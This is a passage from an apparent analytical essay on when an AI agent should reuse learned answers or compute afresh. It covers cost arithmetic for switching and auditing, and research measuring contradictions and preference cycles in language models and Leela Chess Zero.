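For a $20 refund, the agent should skip the same $3 check, because it would approve the refund whatever the check found. About 90% of the claims the check flags would be false, so approving a flagged claim would cost about $18 on average. Rejecting it would cost about $30 on average, because of the 10% chance of losing a good customer. These calculations assume that the fresh answers are sound, though separate runs of reasoning can contradict one another.

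Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by judging each step as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This can make the agent stop too early when no single step would change its decision but two together would.

Snell and colleagues adjusted their strategy to the difficulty of each question and matched a standard method with as little as a quarter of the test-time compute, for example 64 attempts instead of 256. But to estimate the difficulty, they had the model attempt each question 2,048 times, and they left those attempts out of the compute total. An agent in use would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

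### Three ways of switching

During the dispute over universal plans, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested that one of the stored actions could be "plan". The agent looks up what to do as usual, and in some situations it finds an instruction to work out the answer. Switching from lookup to planning this way takes almost no extra computation. However, the designers have to decide in advance which situations need planning, and they won't foresee all of them. Reasoning models use a learned version of this switch when they adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

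The neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain switches between two systems for choosing actions. In their theory, one system plans by predicting the consequences of each action, and the other stores a value for each action from past experience. Each system also tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, and the one with less uncertainty controls the animal's behaviour.

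Early in training, planning is more reliable because it makes better use of limited experience. With practice, the habit system's stored values become more accurate, but planning still involves approximations at every step, so habit eventually takes over. This fits Adams's finding that rats kept pressing a lever for unwanted food only after long training. A task with two actions and two foods gives the habit system more to learn, so planning stays in control for longer.

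Statisticians use a more explicit test. They train a network on simulated data to estimate the posterior, which is the probability of each possible value of an unknown quantity given the data. For a real dataset, they first check whether it resembles the simulated ones. Then they draw, say, 1,000 values from the network's answer and weight each one by

probability under the statistical model / probability under the network

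An accurate network gives nearly equal weights, so its answer is poor if a few values carry most of the weight. When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the effective number of values is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one value has half the total weight and the other 999 share the rest equally, the 1,000 values count as only about four. The statisticians then fall back on slower sampling, which explores the possible values step by step using the statistical model itself.

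This lets them keep the fast answer for most datasets and compute the slow one only when the test fails. But the weights come only from values the network proposed, so if it has missed a whole range of plausible values, the weights can look fine and the test can still pass.

### When the agent doesn't notice that a decision is new

A switch protects an agent only if it detects the cases where the learned answer is unreliable. Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory shows how detection can fail. A rat's stored value for pressing the lever comes from many rewarded presses. If the food later makes the rat ill away from the lever, neither that value nor the habit system's confidence in it changes, so the habit system stays in control. An agent can fail in the same way when a decision looks familiar but has changed in a way that its confidence measure doesn't reflect.

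Suppose the shop receives 100,000 requests, of which 6,000 are so new that the learned answers are unreliable. A learned answer costs 5 cents and a fresh one costs 55 cents. The switch catches 90% of the new requests and sends those 5,400 to fresh computation. The agent gives learned answers to the other 600 and gets half of them wrong, and each mistake costs $50.

The computing costs about $7,700, compared with $55,000 for computing everything afresh. The 300 mistakes cost $15,000, about twice as much as the computing. The switch is still a good investment, but catching 95% of the new requests instead of 90% would save another $7,350.

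To find these mistakes, the shop needs the agent to record its confidence each time it uses a learned answer. The shop then checks a random sample of those answers, including the most confident ones, and logs the errors. Reviewing the cases that the agent sent to fresh computation wouldn't reveal these mistakes, because the agent was confident in its learned answers and didn't send those cases.

Suppose the agent claims to be 99.9% sure of each of its 94,600 learned answers, and is right about the 94,000 familiar requests. If the shop checks 5% of all the answers, or 4,730, it should find about five errors if the claim holds throughout. Because the agent made 300 mistakes on new requests, the shop will find about 20, far more than chance could plausibly explain. Checking by fresh computation costs about $2,600. A person should do some of the checks, because fresh computation may rely on the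 same learned estimates and repeat their mistakes, as KataGo's search did.

The shop can also use the log to decide what to change. If most of the extra errors involve one product or began in the same week, the shop can send all such requests to fresh computation until it has retrained the agent. If the errors are scattered, the agent is overconfident in general, and the shop should require more confidence before accepting a learned answer.

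## Checking that fresh computation makes decisions coherent

Two careful computations with different small errors can contradict each other, and an agent that looks at only one of them can't detect the contradiction. This is a problem for the objection from new decisions, which assumes that an agent can stay coherent by computing afresh.

### Comparing three options in pairs

Suppose an agent is choosing among three job offers. By its own standards, A is better than B and B is better than C. It compares the offers two at a time, estimating both values from scratch each time. The estimates are noisy, so it ranks A and B correctly only 70% of the time, and the same is true of B and C. A and C are further apart in value, so it ranks them correctly 85% of the time.

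Its three answers can form a cycle in two ways:

- It gets A–B and B–C right but A–C wrong, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.15, or 7.35%.
- It gets A–B and B–C wrong but A–C right, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.85, or 7.65%.

So the agent ends up with circular preferences like the hire's in 15% of trials, although its underlying values are in perfect order.

More computation makes cycles rarer. If the agent averages four independent estimates each time, its typical error halves. It then ranks neighbouring offers correctly 85% of the time and the best and worst offers correctly 98% of the time, and a cycle appears in about 3% of trials. With 16 estimates, a cycle appears in about 3 trials in 10,000. But offers that are half as far apart need four times as many estimates for the same result. If the offers are practically equal, every comparison is a coin toss and a quarter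 of trials produce a cycle, though little is then at stake.

An agent that estimates each offer once and keeps the number never has this problem, because three fixed numbers always form a ranking, even if it is the wrong one. It also needs only three estimates instead of six, and with 20 offers it would need 20 instead of 380.

The example assumes that the errors are independent. A steady error, such as always overrating offer B, creates no cycles, so how often fresh computations contradict each other depends on how much their errors change from one computation to the next, which we can only find out by measuring.

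### Contradictions in forecasts and chess

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions in models' answers to questions nobody knows the right answers to. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 1,220 versions of 380 questions about the future. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and the researchers took the median of several runs. The table gives the share of strong violations.

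| What coherent forecasts must do | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Give the same probability when the wording changes | 31% | 13% |
| Change in the only possible direction over time (a world record can't get worse) | 42% | 16% |
| Obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

Bayes' rule requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B, since both equal the chance that A and B both happen. The last row looks much worse than the others partly because its test was stricter. For an event and its opposite, a gap of more than 20 percentage points counted as a strong violation. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the gap, so a gap of just over 4 points counted.

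Fluri and colleagues also asked the models the same question four times to see how much their answers varied by chance. Randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations. This limits the remedy in the job example, because averaging more runs removes only random errors. If one wording of a question raises the forecast and another lowers it, the two averages will still differ after a thousand runs.

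The contradictions were rarer in decisions about bail. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, given a few facts about each, and then made some of the criminal records worse or better. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. The researchers suspect that having so few facts made it easier for the model to apply a simple, mostly consistent rule.

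A second project, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), measured how badly forecasts contradict each other. It treated each forecast as a price in a betting market and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee. In a market with a $1 subsidy, a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60% loses about 1 cent. One who gives them 89% and 1% is also off by ten points but loses nearly 6 cents, because this kind of market penalizes errors more heavily in forecasts near 0% or 100%.

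The researchers counted any guaranteed profit of at least 1 cent as a failure. On questions from real prediction markets, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite and 56% of the checks on rewording. It failed only 24% of the checks on whether the probability of two events both happening fell within the range set by their separate probabilities. Its average loss over all ten kinds of check was about 6 cents per set of linked questions. These failure rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, since a ten-point gap now counted as a failure. All these models are old, and current ones may contradict themselves much less.

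Chess allows a cleaner test of whether more computation would help. Fluri and colleagues ran Leela Chess Zero, including its search, on positions where the board can be changed in some way without affecting the game. For example, rotating the board makes no difference when there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When the researchers rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions, its score changed by more than 0.05 in 20% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

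Leela ran without any randomness, so these contradictions came entirely from the way the board was facing. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, a hundredfold reduction would take 160 to 6,100 times as much search.

### Stable preferences and scattered errors

Other researchers have used "coherence" to mean different things, and their results only seem to conflict. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked most questions ten times, presented the options in both orders, and then tried to explain all the choices by giving each outcome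 an average value and a spread.

This worked better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced cycles, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The fitted values also predicted choices that weren't used in the fitting. In larger models, the value of a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Simple formulas could recover the values from activity inside the network, which suggests that the models use something like a common scale.

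This is good evidence that a model can be coherent about hundreds of varied outcomes, but it doesn't support the case for fresh computation. The prompt told the models to reply with only "A" or "B", so they had no room to reason. They gave what this report calls learned answers, and the coherence of those answers came from training.

There are also reasons to think that the test overstates the models' coherence. Even large models sometimes chose whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 preference. Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging by arguing that models express indifference this way. GPT-4o, for example, picked whichever came first when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in either order. Averaging also made the fitted values more accurate, which supports their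 interpretation.

An opponent could still exploit the model's habit of picking the first option. Suppose the model also does this when the amount is $2,500 or $3,500. A trader who writes the menus could list $2,500 first to buy the model's car, then list the car first to sell it back for $3,500. The model would lose $1,000, although the averaged data show only that it had no strong preference.

A better test of decisions is whether the models act on these values when they answer freely. When the researchers asked questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many options, but the ranking doesn't explain the other choices, which make up nearly 40%.

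An agent whose ranking has no cycles can also make choices that conflict over time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted larger models better. On a hyperbolic curve, a sum is worth its amount divided by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k is a constant. If k is 0.1 per month, the agent values $1,080 in a month at about $982, so it prefers $1,000 today. But it also prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. It would pay $5 now to switch from the $1,000 to the $1,080, and another $5 in a year to switch back. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the curve as a sign that larger models care about the long term, but a model that applied it afresh at each date would keep reversing its plans.

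Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used a different measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. Their measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error.

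Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in attempts longer than the median, although these were about as accurate. Long reasoning could still be a symptom of uncertainty rather than its cause, and they did not test the mechanism.

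Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging separate attempts worked better. With o4-mini on science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, up to the 32 tried, while bias stayed the same. This matches the job-offer arithmetic. The researchers point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average attempts, because it can't take back an action and try again.

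The effect of model size also depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can be higher even when variance is lower. If a small model has 60 units of bias and 40 of variance, and a large one has 20 and 30, the large model varies less, but its error-incoherence is 60% compared with the small model's 40%.

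| Research | What it compares | What a perfect score means |
|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues, Paleka and colleagues | Answers to logically linked questions | No set of answers breaks a rule of logic or probability |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices between many pairs of outcomes | One set of values explains every choice |
| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated answers to the same question | Any errors are the same every time |

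Choices with low variance can still be incoherent, since circular preferences like the hire's can be perfectly steady. But high variance makes cycles likely when an agent decides each comparison separately, so the results on long reasoning are relevant here.

### Making separate answers agree

The most direct fix is to give the agent one value function, which assigns a number to each option, and to base every comparison on those numbers. As in the job example, this rules out cycles as long as the numbers stay fixed. If the agent recalculates them for each comparison with new errors, the cycles come back.

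A fixed function can still assign different values to equivalent inputs. Leela always gives the same board the same score, but it gives a different score when the position is turned sideways. Likewise, if an agent values a contract at $100 under one description and $70 under another, a trader can buy it from the agent for $70 under the second description and sell it back for $100 under the first. Someone has to train or program the function to ignore differences in wording that don't matter. The function also has to cover options whose value depends on other choices, which takes far more computation.

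Another repair is to keep a record of past decisions and reject any choice that would conflict with it. Suppose the agent has chosen offer A over B and B over C. If someone then proposes swapping A for C, the agent doesn't need to estimate anything, because the record already implies that A is better.

The job example shows how much this reduces accuracy. The agent compares A with B and B with C as before. In 49% of trials it gets both right, and the record then implies the right answer for A and C. In 9% it gets both wrong, and the record implies the wrong answer. In the other 42% the record doesn't imply an answer, so the agent compares A and C directly and is right 85% of the time. Overall, it ranks A and C correctly in 84.7% of trials, compared with 85% without the record. It also skips more than half of the final comparisons and never produces a cycle.

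But keeping a record also makes early mistakes permanent. With a record, the agent gets all three comparisons wrong, and so reverses the ranking, in 9% of trials, compared with about 1% without one. The agent could reopen old decisions when it has better evidence, but it would then have to revise every decision that depends on them. Otherwise, it would be like the hire who updated only some preferences after the rent went up.

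Both repairs bring back stored results, because a fixed value function is a learned or remembered answer and a record is a memory of earlier computations. Someone who makes the objection from new decisions could reply that the agent can build its record while it works, so training doesn't have to provide it. That is a fair point, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that reuse needs recurring decisions. Although every job offer may be new, the agent can use the value it once placed on a shorter commute to judge all of them.

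The agent can avoid relying on stored results by working out linked decisions together. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple version of this by telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both at once. Strong violations between an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule did not improve.

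Paleka and colleagues built a more elaborate version called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it generates related questions, gets a forecast for each from an ordinary model, and finds the set of consistent forecasts that a trader would use to make the largest guaranteed profit. It then returns the forecast from that set for the original question. With GPT-4o-mini, this made forecasts more consistent on the kinds of check it corrected for, but it didn't reliably help with other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

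The correction doesn't guarantee consistency even on the check it targets. Suppose the model gives a question 50%, a rewording of it 60%, and a rewording of that rewording 70%. When someone asks the original question, the program corrects the first pair and answers about 55%. When someone asks the first rewording, the program pairs it with the second and answers about 65%. The two answers still differ by about 10 points because each comes from a different joint computation.

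The researchers found that repeating the correction on its own results helped, but the number of forecasts needed grows quickly with each repetition. If each level needs forecasts for two questions from the level below, four levels take 16 ordinary forecasts for one answer, plus the work of writing the questions. A check that links four questions would take 256 forecasts. Working out decisions jointly also requires the agent to know which decisions are linked. It can plan a flight and a hotel together, but it can't include a job offer that won't arrive until next year.

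### What a contradiction costs when a decision never recurs

A money pump is less alarming if the trades happen only once. The hire in the dean's office loses $60 on one trip around the cycle. To take more, the dean has to discover which preferences are circular and then offer the same contracts again. A person loses no money this way from two contradictory decisions that nobody ever connects.

An agent that computes everything afresh can be exploited by anyone who can ask again, even though its errors are random and a cycle that appears today may be gone tomorrow. Suppose the agent holds offer A, and a trader proposes swapping it for a worse offer, B, for a negligible fee. If the agent refuses 70% of the time and recalculates on every request, it has a 97% chance of accepting at least once in ten requests. Recording its first refusal and reusing that answer would prevent this.

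A company may run thousands of copies of one agent, so a fraudster can also test a decision on many different copies, even if each customer faces it only once. Deliberate searching finds more weaknesses, too. When Fluri and colleagues used a program to look for chess positions that would make Leela contradict itself, it found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as random sampling.

Incoherence can do harm even when no opponent exploits it and no decision is repeated. Suppose someone is deciding whether to live in the city without a car or in the country with one. Either plan is worth $10,000 to them, but a mismatch, such as a house in the country and no car, is worth only $2,000. The choice is so close that they could go either way. If they decide about the house in March and the car in June, each from scratch, they end up with a mismatch half the time, for an average of $6,000.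 Remembering the March decision would raise the average to $10,000, even if they got no better at judging cities.

This loss belongs in e, the expected loss of a fresh computation in the break-even sum. Estimating e by testing one decision at a time will leave this loss out, because each of the two mismatched decisions looks reasonable by itself.

For isolated decisions, accuracy matters more than coherence. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, but after that move it put the chance at 0%. The contradiction revealed a blunder, but the move would have lost the game even if Leela had consistently rated both positions at 68%. ArbitrageForecaster's results suggest the same thing, since its forecasts became more consistent but not reliably more accurate.

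Whether an incoherent agent has any reason to change is a harder question. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes an assistant that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week. The assistant accepts an upgrade to $7 because it includes morning classes, then saves $1 by limiting the owner to evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 for a membership that is no better than the original, even though no trade was repeated.

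Grace is replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility function. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't fallen for a money pump, because they may have wanted the trip. On this view, perhaps the assistant wanted that sequence of gym contracts. Grace answers that the agent's actual preferences are what count, and its behaviour may not reveal them. If the assistant only wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it has failed by its own standards.

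She sees three ways this could lead to more coherent agents: the agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent competitors may replace it. But she says nobody knows how strong these pressures are, and that people remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. In a footnote, she also doubts that a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform.

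The hire's case makes that doubt understandable. Losing $60 looks like pure waste, but the hire considered each swap worth more than the $20 it cost. If the preferences really are circular, it isn't clear why the hire should trust the feeling that the money was wasted over the feeling that every swap was an improvement. Reversing any one of the three preferences would remove the cycle, but the cycle doesn't show which one to reverse.

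The doubt is much weaker for the agent with the three job offers, because its values were never circular. The cycle came from errors in estimating them, which the agent can regard as mistakes and would want to avoid if doing so took little enough effort. The people who use an agent may also have their own reasons to change it, whatever it prefers. In another of Grace's examples, an owner who wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball has an assistant that pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday. The assistant may be coherent and value red balls more on Tuesdays, but the owner would still want to change it.
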